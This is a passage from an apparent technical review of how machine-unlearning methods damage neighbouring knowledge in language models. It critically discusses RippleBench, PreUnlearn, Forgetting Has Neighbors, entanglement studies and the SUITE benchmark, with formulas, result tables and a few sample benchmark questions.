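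The *ripple effect* at distance $x$ from the target $c$ is the average knowledge-delta over all concepts at that distance in some collection $\mathcal{K}$, here Wikipedia:

$$\mathcal{R}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{c'\sim\mathcal{K}\,|\,d(c,c')=x}\left[\Delta_U(\theta,\theta')(c')\right].$$

In an invented example, a model has unlearned anthrax and a tester checks two concepts at each of three distances.

| Distance | Concept | Before | After | Knowledge-delta | Ripple effect |
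|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthrax vaccines | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 1 | Anthrax in cattle | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 50 | Tetanus | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 50 | Penicillin | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 500 | Volcanoes | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 500 | Chess | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The curve falls from 0.35 to 0.10 to 0.01. Its value at distance 50 would be the same if both concepts had lost 10 points, so an average over one distance can still hide the loss of a subject, as the overall MMLU score hid the loss in virology.

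### From exam questions to Wikipedia articles

Rinberg and colleagues applied their method to WMDP-Bio in four steps, using the language model Claude Sonnet 4 for all but the second.

1. **Topics.** Claude assigns each of the 1,273 exam questions to a topic. A question about how anthrax toxin forms, for instance, goes to *Bacillus anthracis*. This gives 584 seed topics.
2. **Neighbours.** A search tool called WikiRAG represents every article in the English Wikipedia as an embedding, a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning. For each seed topic it ranks the 1,000 closest articles.
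3. **Facts.** Claude extracts factual statements from each article.
4. **Questions.** Claude turns those facts into five multiple-choice questions per article, each with four options.

The dataset has 352,961 different questions on about 70,000 articles, with some 2,700 at each rank. At 70 percent accuracy, the margin of error for a single rank is about 2 points, or somewhat more because five questions share each article. TOFU's 117 world-fact questions would have a margin of about 8 points at the same accuracy.

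Each question appears at about 7.7 ranks on average, because one article can be a neighbour of several seed topics. This blurs the curve, since the methods tested were meant to remove all the hazardous biology at once. An article on smallpox might rank fifth for one seed topic and six hundredth for ricin. If the model has forgotten about smallpox, its wrong answers count at both ranks, so some of the damage plotted far from one target is actually close to another. Rinberg and colleagues considered using only each article's smallest distance, which would suit this experiment better, but kept the duplicates for simplicity.

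### Where the distance measure goes wrong

The closest articles to two of the seed topics show how much the quality of the ranking varies.

| Rank | 2001 anthrax attacks | Agent Orange |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthrax weaponization | Agent Orange (album) |
| 2 | Bruce Edwards Ivins | Citrus Red 2 |
| 3 | Bacillus anthracis | Rainbow Herbicides |
| 4 | 2003 ricin letters | 1975 LaGuardia Airport bombing |
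| 5 | 1995 France bombings | Orange (word) |
| 6 | 2000 millennium attack plots | Blood orange |
| 7 | 23andMe data leak | Orange (colour) |

Agent Orange is a herbicide that the US military used as a weapon, and only the third article in its list is about such herbicides. A model that had lost all knowledge of these herbicides could still answer questions about an album, a food dye and a fruit. The curve would then show high accuracy right next to the target, so the removal would look more precise than it was.

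The same rank can also indicate different degrees of relatedness for different topics. An article at rank 400 from influenza may still be closely related, because Wikipedia has many articles on viruses, while one at rank 50 from the Hadza people of Tanzania may be off the subject. For the influenza B virus, ranks 50 to 100 include rhinovirus, and ranks 250 to 500 include herd immunity and DNA sequencing. Articles beyond rank 500 include Berkeley DB, which is database software.

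The revised version therefore uses cosine similarity as its main measure of distance. This is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. Rinberg and colleagues prefer it because they think its values can be interpreted in absolute terms and compared across topics. The documentation for the embedding model, *bge base en*, advises against reading the values this way, because similarities mostly fall between 0.6 and 1. Even unrelated texts therefore score above 0.5, and only the order of the scores matters. Switching to cosine similarity doesn't help with Agent Orange either, because both measures use the same embeddings.

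Closeness between texts may also be a poor guide to where damage spreads. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivUn*, trained models to forget some of the personal details in a collection of emails from the company Enron, and measured how far the models also forgot details that were not in the unlearning data. They compared this with three measures of how closely the details were associated:

| Measure of association | Correlation with forgetting |
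|---|---|
| Dot product of gradients | 0.73 |
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.36 |
| Links between senders and recipients | −0.04 |

The strong result for gradients is unsurprising, given the earlier formula for how damage spreads between questions. Email addresses also have few connections in meaning, so the links might predict more for biology. Internal similarity did predict some damage to ordinary facts in GONE, where Dahal and colleagues found that answer probability differed by 10 percent between the retained facts most and least similar to the forgotten ones.

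### What human workers could confirm

Rinberg and colleagues paid 61 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to check each step of the pipeline. The workers gave more than 5,200 responses on two sets of material. One set came from questions in the WMDP-Bio benchmark that Claude had judged easy, and the other covered 100 common topics, such as photosynthesis and gravity.

| Share of correct responses | Common topics | Easy WMDP-Bio questions |
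|---|---|---|
| Choosing which of two articles is closer to a topic | 43% | 62% |
| Answering a question with the extracted facts shown | 71% | 76% |
| Answering a question without them | 46% | 48% |
| Matching an article to its topic | 90% | 85% |
| Matching a question to its topic | 85% | 96% |

The workers could also reply "equally related" or "I don't know" when comparing articles, which partly explains the low scores in the first row. When one article was among the ten nearest and the other was far away, they agreed with the ranking 85 to 97 percent of the time. When both were far away (for example, one between ranks 100 and 250 and the other beyond 500), agreement fell to chance. The ranking is therefore more reliable for separating articles into a few broad bands of distance than as a continuous scale, and Rinberg and colleagues recommend comparing bands.

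The facts clearly help people answer the questions, but about a quarter of the answers were wrong even with the facts on the screen. Some of those errors may come from careless work (each task paid five cents) and others from faulty questions. Because the workers weren't specialists, the study also provides little evidence about the harder biology questions, which make up much of the benchmark.

### Eight methods on one curve

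The main experiment used unlearned versions of Llama3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had already released. Three of the eight methods were gradient difference, RMU, and RMU with adversarial training (RMU-LAT). The other five work as follows:

- **ELM** trains the model to imitate one that knows nothing about the field.
- **RepNoise** pushes the internal representations of harmful text towards random noise.
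- **Representation rerouting** sends those representations in directions unrelated to the original ones.
- **TAR** trains the model to resist later fine-tuning that would restore the knowledge.
- **PB&J** learns projections of the model's activations that harm performance on the forget text but little else.

All eight methods lowered accuracy most near the target and less at greater distances. ELM's accuracy recovered smoothly with distance. TAR and gradient difference did the most damage, with steep losses at every distance. In the first version of the results, both reduced accuracy at rank 1 by more than 25 percent relative to the original model, while RMU-LAT, representation rerouting and PB&J caused more moderate drops. Representation rerouting and PB&J also stayed close to the original model's accuracy at large distances.

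Rinberg and colleagues argue that the usual tests don't show this detail, since earlier work reported only minimal losses on MMLU for the same models. That is plausible for damage near the target, but less so for TAR and gradient difference, because losses that extend to unrelated Wikipedia articles should also lower scores on a general exam like MMLU.

The questions themselves cause small bumps at the same distances in every method's curve. Plotting the knowledge-delta instead of raw accuracy removes the bumps that also appear in the original model's curve.

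Each method also had eight checkpoints, saved at different stages of unlearning. RMU's accuracy declined steadily from one checkpoint to the next. ELM's fell sharply near the target and then partly recovered. Gradient difference's also dropped steeply, then partly recovered. At ranks 1, 50 and 500, methods that caused more forgetting near the target tended to do more damage.

This makes it risky to rank methods by the height of their curves. Suppose one method has a ripple effect of 0.30 at rank 1 and 0.10 at rank 500, and another has 0.12 and 0.04. The second does less damage at rank 500, but for both methods the loss there is a third of the loss at rank 1, so the second may simply have unlearned less. Chang and Lee avoided this problem by tuning every method to a similar level of forgetting before comparing the damage.

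ELM's curves were nearly identical on Llama-3, Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the curve depends on the unlearning method rather than the model, and for ELM the evidence is good. For RMU, the description of the additional experiments lists only Zephyr, although a caption refers to four model families. The other six methods were tested only on Llama-3. In other studies, RMU's effect on MMLU also differed a lot between Yi-34B and Qwen3-8B, so its curve may depend on the model or the settings.

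### The gap beside the target

The unlearned models did much worse on the original WMDP-Bio questions than on RippleBench questions about the nearest articles. Rinberg and colleagues call this the "bomb-next-door" gap. It appears for most methods and is larger when they plot the results by rank than by cosine similarity, because rank exaggerates small differences between close articles.

They interpret the gap as shallow removal, meaning that unlearning suppresses particular wordings but leaves the underlying concept in place. If so, a tester who sees only the WMDP score may think the model has lost a concept when it has lost only "the exact items used during training".

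The standard WMDP forget texts for biology are research papers and do not include the exam questions. If the released models used those texts for unlearning, the process cannot have targeted the wording of the questions, but it may still have removed only what those papers contain.

The gap could also be a sign of precise removal. A WMDP question may ask for a specialist detail about modifying a virus, while a question from the virus's Wikipedia article may ask when scientists discovered it. A well-targeted method would make the model fail the first question but still answer the second.

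Differences between the two question sets could also account for part of the gap. Experts wrote the WMDP questions, and Claude wrote the RippleBench questions from encyclopaedia articles. Rinberg and colleagues argue that the way they built the benchmark cannot explain the gap, because the human study found no decline in question quality with distance. But that study compared RippleBench questions with each other, not with WMDP questions.

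RippleBench has an uneven answer key, with A correct for 10 percent of questions, B for 38 percent, C for 44 percent and D for 8 percent. A model that always chose C would score 44 percent, compared with 25 percent on an exam with an even key. Rinberg and colleagues write that the uneven key doesn't affect comparisons before and after unlearning, since both models answer the same questions. This is true only if unlearning doesn't change which letter the model prefers when it is unsure.

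A tester could separate the two interpretations by rewording the WMDP questions while keeping the same facts, and by having experts sort the nearest RippleBench questions into harmful and harmless. If the model can answer the reworded WMDP questions, the removal was shallow. The removal was precise if the model fails those and the harmful RippleBench questions but answers the harmless ones.

### The Erasure Illusion: related content that should also go

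Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, looked for shallow removal by testing the model on material derived from the forget set. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 12 fantasy novels and fan fiction based on them, then used NPO to remove one of the novels. They chose a novel published after the model's pretraining data ended, so the model could only have learned it in fine-tuning.

Jia and colleagues scored sentences from that novel's fan fiction with Min-K%, a measure that uses the least probable tokens in a text to estimate whether the model trained on it. The further a sentence was from the novel in the model's embedding space, the less forgotten it appeared. On a RippleBench plot, this pattern would look like healthy recovery with distance. They consider it a failure, because the fan fiction builds on the novel and someone who wants the novel's ideas removed would want the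 fan fiction forgotten too.

The experiment doesn't show that unlearning failed, though. The model had also trained directly on the fan fiction, which was not in the forget set. A reference model retrained without the forget set would have learned those sentences too, so Min-K% should still identify them as training data.

To test other material, Jia and colleagues generated *surrogate* sentences in three steps:

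1. They fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the forget text.
2. They used the models to continue and rephrase sentences from that text, while an optimisation step pushed the results away from it in embedding space.
3. They kept fluent, distant sentences that the fine-tuned copy found clearly more probable than the original model did. They treated this increase as evidence that a sentence drew on the forget text.

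They then used NPO and RMU to remove three kinds of text from three models and compared 100 surrogates with the forget text on seven measures of forgetting. The average scores differed by more than half a standard deviation in 61.1 percent of the 126 comparisons. Counting the published results by direction shows that the type of text matters a lot.

| Forget text | Surrogates less forgotten | Surrogates more forgotten | Smaller difference |
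|---|---|---|---|
| Fantasy novel | 38 | 0 | 4 |
| Toxic comments | 15 | 2 | 25 |
| WMDP biology papers | 15 | 7 | 20 |

The evidence that related text looks less forgotten is consistent for the novel but mixed for the biology papers, which matter most for RippleBench. One measure divides a sentence's likelihood by how much information it contains after compression. On that measure, the biology surrogates looked more forgotten in all six unlearned models.

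Even the results for the novel need a baseline, because Jia and colleagues compared scores after unlearning without subtracting the scores from before it. Models often assign higher probability to model-written text than to human-written text, so some of the gap may have existed before unlearning. Jia and colleagues repeated one NPO experiment with four random seeds and found a similar gap each time, which rules out an unlucky run but not a gap that was already there.

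How much forbidden knowledge the surrogates contain is also uncertain. Fine-tuning can make a sentence more probable because the sentence shares the novel's style. One topic-modelling tool placed 63 percent of the surrogates outside every topic in the novel, but a test based on word use placed 87 percent in the novel's five largest topics.

Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the unlearning methods may be at fault rather than the measures, but argue that a good measure should report the worst result across the forget text and related material. They apply this standard only when the aim is to remove knowledge, as with copyright or safety. If the aim is to delete particular personal records, the model may keep related text.

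### What a good curve would look like

Rinberg and colleagues suggest that when someone wants to remove a whole field, the accuracy loss should be large near the target and small far away. They don't prescribe the shape of the curve in between, because different uses call for different trade-offs. Removing one fact might call for a loss only at distance zero, while removing weapons-related virology might justify losses over many nearby articles. Distance alone cannot determine where the loss should stop, because a harmless article and a hazardous one can be equally close to the target.

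*Forgetting Has Neighbors* avoids having to choose a shape by comparing the unlearned model with a retrained reference $\theta_R$. In the notation used here, the loss becomes

$$U(\theta_R,c)-U(\theta',c),$$

which should be zero at every distance. A drop that retraining would also cause no longer counts as damage. When the researchers removed the digit 9 from an image classifier, the digits most similar to 9 in the model's representations lost the most accuracy relative to retraining. They also proved, for a simplified classifier, that training on all the retained examples can restore the right answers on those examples while leaving errors on other examples close to the forget set.

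Retraining Llama-3 without the hazardous biology text would be expensive, but the filtered and unfiltered models from Deep Ignorance could approximate the comparison. The difference between their RippleBench curves would show roughly how much nearby knowledge is lost when the training data excludes the hazardous text.

Any such curve would still cover only part of what a model can do. RippleBench has tested unlearning in only one field, biosecurity, and used its set of common topics only for the human study. All its questions are multiple choice, a format that missed some of the damage to written answers in the work by Fan and colleagues. Its source, Wikipedia, covers facts much better than practical laboratory skills, and the questions don't test whether a model can hold a conversation or write a program. Where a method used WikiText to preserve general knowledge, as RMU usually does, the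 distant questions may come from articles like those in its retain data, which would make the curve overstate how well the method preserves distant knowledge.

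## PreUnlearn: predicting where the damage will fall

RippleBench's curves and the search for knowledge holes both need a model that has already undergone unlearning. In *PreUnlearn* (June 2026), Su, Shah and Le try to estimate the damage in advance, from the texts alone. A developer could then compare several forget sets, or decide which neighbouring subjects need retain data, before running any unlearning.

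### Damage on three groups of passages

Su and colleagues split the Wikipedia articles in WikiText-103 into passages and grouped those with similar embeddings into ten topics. They drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each topic and unlearned each of the 100 sets separately. They did this with two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and three methods: gradient ascent without retain data, NPO, and UNDIAL, which trains a model to copy its own original predictions but with lower scores for the words it should forget.

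PreUnlearn tests each unlearned model on three tiers: the forget set, other passages on the same topic, and passages on the other nine topics. The score is the perplexity after unlearning divided by the perplexity before. For Llama unlearned with gradient ascent, it also uses a multiple-choice quiz generated from the passages.

| Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent | Perplexity ratio | Quiz accuracy (%) | Points lost |
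|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.20 | 61.4 → 52.1 | 9.3 |
| Same topic | 3.80 | 57.9 → 54.3 | 3.6 |
| Other topics | 2.42 | 59.0 → 56.2 | 2.9 |

Average perplexity ratios fell in this order for both models and all three methods, but their sizes varied a lot. Gradient ascent raised Qwen's perplexity on the forget set almost 13-fold, while NPO and UNDIAL raised it by 5 to 65 percent.

The quiz only partly supports the order. The model lost clearly more accuracy on the forget set than elsewhere, but the losses on the same topic and on other topics differ by only 0.7 points, and no error bars are given. Perplexity separates these two tiers much better, though it also rises when a model gets worse at predicting style and phrasing. The removal was also incomplete, since the model still answered 52 percent of the forget-set questions correctly.

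The order holds on average but varies between pairs of topics. Removing some topics damaged many others, and some topics were damaged no matter which topic the model had to forget. A few passages became slightly easier to predict. Su and colleagues report that damage varied 2.15-fold across the 100 forget sets under the same settings. They give the same figure for the ratio between the first and last tiers (5.20 divided by 2.42), so one of the two may be a mistake.

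### The collateral damage ratio

To compare runs that forgot different amounts, Su and colleagues define the *collateral damage ratio* for a forget set $f$ and an evaluation set $e$, the passages whose damage they want to know:

$$\rho_{f,e}=\frac{\log\left(\mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{after}}/\mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{before}}\right)}{\log\left(\mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{after}}/\mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{before}}\right)}.$$

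Each logarithm is simply the rise in the average error per token. A ratio of 0 means that the evaluation set suffered no damage, 1 means that it suffered as much as the forget set, and anything above 1 means that it suffered more. The averages for Llama with gradient ascent give

$$\frac{\ln 3.80}{\ln 5.20}\approx 0.81 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\ln 2.42}{\ln 5.20}\approx 0.54.$$

Gradient ascent therefore damaged passages on the same topic about four fifths as much as it damaged the forget set, and passages on other topics more than half as much, so by this measure it was barely targeted.

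Dividing by the forgetting achieved keeps a weak method from looking selective. For example, a gentler method might raise perplexity 1.5-fold on the forget set and 1.39-fold on the same topic. The 1.39 is much smaller than 3.80, but the ratio is still 0.81, so the gentler method is no more selective. RippleBench's curves don't include this correction.

The ratio can mislead, for example because it is unstable when a method causes very little forgetting. If perplexity on the forget set rises by only 5 percent, a rise of 2 percent on the evaluation set gives a ratio of 0.41, and a rise of 4 percent gives 0.80.

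Extreme forgetting causes the opposite problem, because perplexity on the forget set can keep rising long after the model has lost the facts. Ataee and Triantafillou report perplexity ratios after RMU of about 100 on nearby harmless text and 10,000 on the forget text. These give $\ln 100/\ln 10{,}000=0.5$, which is lower than the 0.54 for gradient ascent on other topics, where perplexity rose only 2.4-fold. Readers therefore need the size of the damage as well as the ratio.

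The ratio is also a valid correction only if damage grows in proportion to forgetting. In Ko and colleagues' LLMU run, most of the damage to adjacent questions came in the last 140 steps, so a ratio measured at one stopping point may not apply at another.

### Predicting the ratio

The task is to estimate $\rho$ for a forget set and an evaluation set before unlearning. The predictor receives 80 numbers about the two sets, but no gradients and no results from unlearned models. Some describe one set, such as the length of its passages or the spread of their embeddings. Others compare the two sets, such as the distance between their *centroids* (average embeddings) or the ratio of their average word counts.

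Su and colleagues trained three kinds of predictor: ridge regression, which uses a weighted sum of the features, and random forests and boosted trees, which combine many decision trees. They used nine topics for cross-validation, each time training on the forget sets from eight and predicting the damage from the ninth topic's forget sets. They kept the tenth topic for a final test.

The table shows which predictor did best in cross-validation for each model and method, and how well it did on the tenth topic. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in $\rho$ that the predictions explain. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

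| | Best predictor in cross-validation | $R^2$ in cross-validation | $R^2$ on the tenth topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | Random forest | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Llama, NPO | Boosted trees | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Llama, UNDIAL | Boosted trees | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | Random forest | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Qwen, NPO | Random forest | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | Boosted trees | 0.83 | 0.87 |

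On an unseen topic, these predictors explained between half and seven eighths of the variation. For Llama with gradient ascent, the average error was 0.07, which is small compared with the 0.27 gap between the two ratios calculated above. But the final test covers only one topic, with ten forget sets, and the results can depend heavily on the choice of predictor. For Qwen with gradient ascent, ridge regression scored 0.75 on the tenth topic and boosted trees scored 0.26, although ridge regression had done worst in cross-validation.

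Cross-validation may also be too easy a test. It withholds the forget sets of one topic, but the evaluation passages come from all topics, so a predictor may already have learned from other forget sets which passages are fragile.

The published rank correlations disagree, so it is unclear how well the predictors rank pairs by risk. A rank correlation of 1 means the predicted order is exactly right. One set of cross-validation results gives 0.93 for gradient ascent and 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL. Another set, for Llama and supposedly from the same procedure, gives 0.54 and 0.59. The disagreement matters because Su and colleagues recommend the tool mainly for ranking.

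The distance between centroids was the most informative feature in the ridge regression, with less damage at greater distances. Other features also contributed, since centroid features alone ranked Llama's pairs less well than the full set for gradient ascent (0.43 against 0.54) and NPO (0.35 against 0.56), though equally well for UNDIAL. Su and colleagues report very high statistical significance for the individual features, but the 10,000 pairs for each model and method come from only 100 unlearned models, so the pairs are not independent.

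Earlier work tried to predict the damage from the forget set alone. *UPCORE* (2025) reports that model utility fell more when the model's internal representations of the forget questions varied more, and suggests leaving out the outliers. Su and colleagues found nearly the opposite, that forget sets did more damage when their passages resembled each other. The two studies used different embeddings, texts and measures of damage, so both results may be right, but neither is yet a general rule for choosing a forget set.

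A forecast should probably also account for whether the model has learned the forget text. *Confess What You Know* (2026) examines gradient ascent on a forget set that mixes memorised text with text the model has never seen. The unseen text did most of the damage to the retain set because its gradient overlapped much more with that of the retain data. The memorised text's gradient overlapped little, which fits the idea that this gradient mostly affects facts about particular people or things. Su and colleagues checked that their models had low perplexity on a sample of the Wikipedia passages, which suggests that the models had learned the text but doesn't establish it for each forget set.

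Su and colleagues trained each predictor on results from 90 unlearning runs with one model, one method and fixed settings. A developer with a single removal request would do better to run the unlearning and test the result. The method makes more sense for a company that expects hundreds of requests for the same model, because each prediction takes little compute once the predictor is trained. The ten topics are also unusually well separated, because Su and colleagues discarded passages that fitted no cluster. Real requests often concern knowledge near the boundary between topics, where a forecast would be most useful and probably hardest.

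### Why damage follows similarity

In *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (May 2026), Dolgova and Stich measure the damage to each example against a retrained reference and explain why the damage concentrates near the forget set.

For linear regression, they work out the effect of gradient ascent on a single forgotten example $x_f$. The extra squared error on a retained example $x_q$, relative to retraining, is approximately

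$$\langle x_q,x_f\rangle^2\cdot c\,\sigma^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the data and $c$ is the same for every retained example. If all the vectors have length 1, the inner product $\langle x_q,x_f\rangle$ is their cosine similarity. An example with similarity 0.9 to the forgotten one then suffers nine times as much extra error as an example with similarity 0.3. The reason is simple: each update moves the weights along $x_f$, and this changes the prediction for $x_q$ only as far as $x_q$ points the same way.

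Dolgova and Stich trace the damage to wrong training targets. Suppose an image classifier has to forget half of its training pictures of couches. A model retrained without them would still recognise many of the removed pictures, because it learned what couches look like from the other half. Random labelling, a common unlearning method for images, instead trains the model to give the removed pictures arbitrary labels. Gradient ascent pushes the model away from "couch" without giving it a better answer. Both methods change the model's predictions in ways that retraining would not, and the change spreads to the remaining couch pictures because they share features with the removed ones.

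The test used CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and removed half of the couch pictures. The table gives average accuracy over five runs. Influence unlearning estimates how the model's weights would have differed without the removed data.

| Accuracy (%) | All retained pictures | Remaining couches | Removed couches | New couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 99.9 | 99.7 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
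| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 66.6 | 68.6 | 31.0 |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6 | 74.6 | 70.6 | 32.0 |
| Random labelling | 94.6 | 88.2 | 73.2 | 50.2 |
| Local teacher | 99.4 | 97.4 | 53.4 | 43.0 |

After gradient ascent, the model recognised the remaining couches slightly less often than the removed ones, so it had not separated the two groups. The overall retain-set score barely reflects this damage, because the remaining couches are such a small part of the set. CIFAR-100 has 500 training pictures per class, so the 250 remaining couches make up about 0.5 percent of the retain set, and a loss of 33 points on them lowers the overall score by less than 0.2 points. When Dolgova and Stich removed 90 percent of the couches, influence unlearning still scored 97.8 percent on the retain set but only 17.6 percent on the remaining couches, compared with 98.8 percent for the reference.

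The last row shows their remedy, *local teacher distillation*. They train a small classifier on the 1,000 retained pictures closest to the forget set and use its predictions for the removed pictures as training targets. Because the small classifier has never seen the removed pictures, its predictions approximate the retrained model's.

A further experiment changed only the pictures used to train the teacher. With random or distant pictures, the teacher recognised almost none of the removed couches, so its targets were wrong. The unlearned model's accuracy on new couches fell to about 38 percent, compared with 43 percent with nearby pictures and 50 percent in the reference. Accuracy on the remaining couches barely changed, probably because the model was still training on them. This fits the theory that retain data protects the examples it contains better than similar ones it leaves out.

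The evidence for wrong targets is still mixed. Random labelling uses the worst targets, yet it came closest to the reference on new couches. But the model still recognised 73 percent of the removed couches, so incomplete forgetting may have protected the new ones.

### Distance inside language models

The theory is that damage should follow overlap inside the model, which PreUnlearn's sentence embeddings capture only indirectly. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested this by changing the overlap itself. They trained six small language models on the same Wikipedia text, but varied the share of training steps, from none to all, in which biology articles could update only a small reserved part of the network. The larger this share, the further apart a model's internal representations of biology and other subjects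 were.

They then removed biology with three methods and compared the models at the same level of forgetting. With RMU and a weighted form of gradient ascent, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much on the retained text as the model with ordinary training. With the third method, which pushes the weights away from their original values while training on retain data, the model with ordinary training lost 1.3 times as much as the most separated models, and the error bars overlapped.

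This is stronger causal evidence than a correlation, because the data and the unlearning methods stayed the same. But the special training also concentrated biology knowledge in a few parameters, which might have made it easier to remove even without the separation. The models had only 254 million parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in larger models.

Overlap also seems to affect which facts inside a forget set disappear. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) reports that, before unlearning, models more easily recalled facts with many strong connections to other facts. After gradient ascent with KL regularisation, those facts were the most likely to be forgotten in all eight combinations of subject and model, although the average correlations were weak (between −0.14 and −0.25). The paper suggests that connected facts share parameters, so every update against one also weakens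 the others.

For collateral damage in an 8-billion-parameter model, the most direct evidence is the finding in *What Should LLMs Forget* (October 2026) that retain examples closer to the forget set lost more ROUGE-L. Xu, Qu and colleagues measured closeness in the model's representation space by the *Mahalanobis distance*,

$$d(x)=\sqrt{(h_x-\mu_f)^{\top}\Sigma_f^{-1}(h_x-\mu_f)},$$

where $h_x$ is the model's representation of the example, $\mu_f$ is the average representation of the forget set, and $\Sigma_f$ describes how the forget set spreads in each direction. A given gap counts for less in a direction in which the forget examples themselves vary widely. Xu and colleagues chose this distance because it separated forget from retain examples better than two alternatives. That is a slightly different job from predicting damage.

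For their remedy, *adaptive neighbourhood sampling*, they sort the retain set $R$ by distance and draw each example in proportion to the weight

$$w(x)=1+\beta\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\mathrm{rank}(x)}{\lceil\alpha|R|\rceil}\right).$$

With 1,000 retain examples, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=3$, the closest example has a weight of 3.97, the fiftieth has 2.5, and all from the hundredth onwards have 1. Training therefore uses the closest example about four times as often as a distant one. The distances hardly changed during training (the rank correlation between steps was 0.998), so calculating them once before unlearning is enough.

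The table shows how adding the sampling affected the reinforcement-learning method's results on RWKU with two training algorithms, PPO and GRPO. The neighbour score was 87.6 before unlearning.

| | Neighbours | Forget, all questions | Forget, adversarial questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, even sampling | 61.6 | 24.0 | 26.8 |
| PPO, adaptive sampling | 67.7 | 23.7 | 32.5 |
| GRPO, even sampling | 65.3 | 22.1 | 31.5 |
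| GRPO, adaptive sampling | 71.1 | 22.6 | 34.0 |

Adaptive sampling recovered about a quarter of the loss on neighbours while the overall forget score stayed about the same. However, scores on the adversarial questions rose with both algorithms, which means those questions elicited more of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. The overall score does not show this because results on the plain questions improved.

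Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a similar leak in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*. They made a classifier forget a set of examples, then restored its accuracy on similar retained ones, adjusting each update to keep the average error on the forget set constant. Accuracy on the forget set rose anyway. The classifier regained accuracy on forgotten examples that resembled the retained ones, while its error on other forgotten examples grew and kept the average constant. Their own method therefore tries to preserve the whole distribution of errors on the forget set.

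### A test set made of nearest neighbours

If damage follows distance inside the model, a tester can use that distance to build a neighbour set. In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026) did this for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. They removed 5,000 training pictures at random and, for each one, found the most similar retained picture of the same class in the original model's embedding space. This *retain-similar* set had 4,575 pictures after they dropped duplicates.

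Contrary to the usual pattern, the baseline method lowered accuracy less on the nearest pictures than on the retain set as a whole. Accuracy was 0.31 points below the retrained reference on the retain-similar set and 0.49 points below it on the whole retain set. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the nearest pictures are typical of their class, and that a model relearns typical pictures more easily than rare ones when it trains on the retain set after unlearning.

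Two features of the design could also explain the result. The forgotten pictures were a random sample from every class, so most of the retain set was probably close to some of them, and the comparison had no truly distant group. The model also trained on the retain-similar pictures after unlearning, which may have restored its performance on them but not on similar new pictures. A fairer test would take the nearest neighbours from pictures the model never trains on.

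The differences are also very small, as a gap of 0.31 points on 4,575 pictures is about 14 pictures. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues conclude that their method, which avoids changing parameters that matter to retained pictures, consistently reduces this damage. The best version that still forgot properly cut the gap to 0.04 points, about two pictures. But four of the ten versions they tried had a larger gap than the baseline.

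## SUITE: sixteen tiers, shared wording and shared sentence form

A neighbour set built around one kind of closeness can miss damage to knowledge that is close in another way. RWKU follows links between people, Chang and Lee copy sentence forms, and RippleBench ranks articles by their embeddings. SUITE, which Peleg and colleagues released in July 2026, combines several kinds of closeness. It has sixteen tiers of subjects at increasing distance from the forget set, questions that share only a sentence form with it, and questions that share only a word. It also has separate retain questions for training and testing, so it can show whether a method protects knowledge in general or only the examples it trains on.

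### 25 facts to forget and 650 questions to keep

SUITE has four forget topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness, and Britney Spears's conservatorship (the court order that put other people in charge of her affairs). Challenger, a US space shuttle, broke up in January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

The model has to forget 25 facts about each topic. A *direct* question names the event, as in "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger vehicle break apart?" An *indirect* question asks for the same answer, 73 seconds, but identifies the event by its date. A *reverse* question gives a fact and asks for the event, as in "Which space shuttle disaster occurred during mission STS-51-L?" The published forget questions, called *SUITE rephrasings*, also include ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank versions of each direct or indirect question.

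The retain questions for the Challenger topic are of the following kinds.

| Kind | Example or subjects | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 0, the shuttle apart from the disaster | "In what year did Space Shuttle Challenger perform its first flight?" | 25 |
| Tiers 1–10 | The Columbia disaster (1), Chernobyl (3), the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse (10) | 250 |
| Tiers 11–15 | The Hubble telescope launch (12), the International Space Station (15) | 125 |
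| Same form | "Can you identify the designated code name of the Manhattan Project's first nuclear test?" | 100 |
| Shared word | "Which American automaker produces the muscle car model named Challenger?" | 50 |
| General knowledge | What is the capital of Australia? (invented example) | 100 |

Peleg and colleagues give the counts for the subject tiers. The other three counts follow from their published averages, which are consistent with a total of 650. The same-form example copies a forget question that begins "Can you identify the official mission code" and changes only the topic.

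Tiers 0 to 10 each have another 25 questions for training, on the same subjects as the test questions. Tiers 11 to 15 have no training questions, so they test whether protection extends to new subjects. The Salem topic has no tier 0.

### Why the retain set shapes what a model forgets

Peleg and colleagues argue that forgetting and retention have to generalise in different ways. The model must forget a few facts however it is asked about them, while retaining all its other knowledge, which is too much to list. The retain examples can only mark out a boundary, and the model has to learn from them where to stop forgetting.

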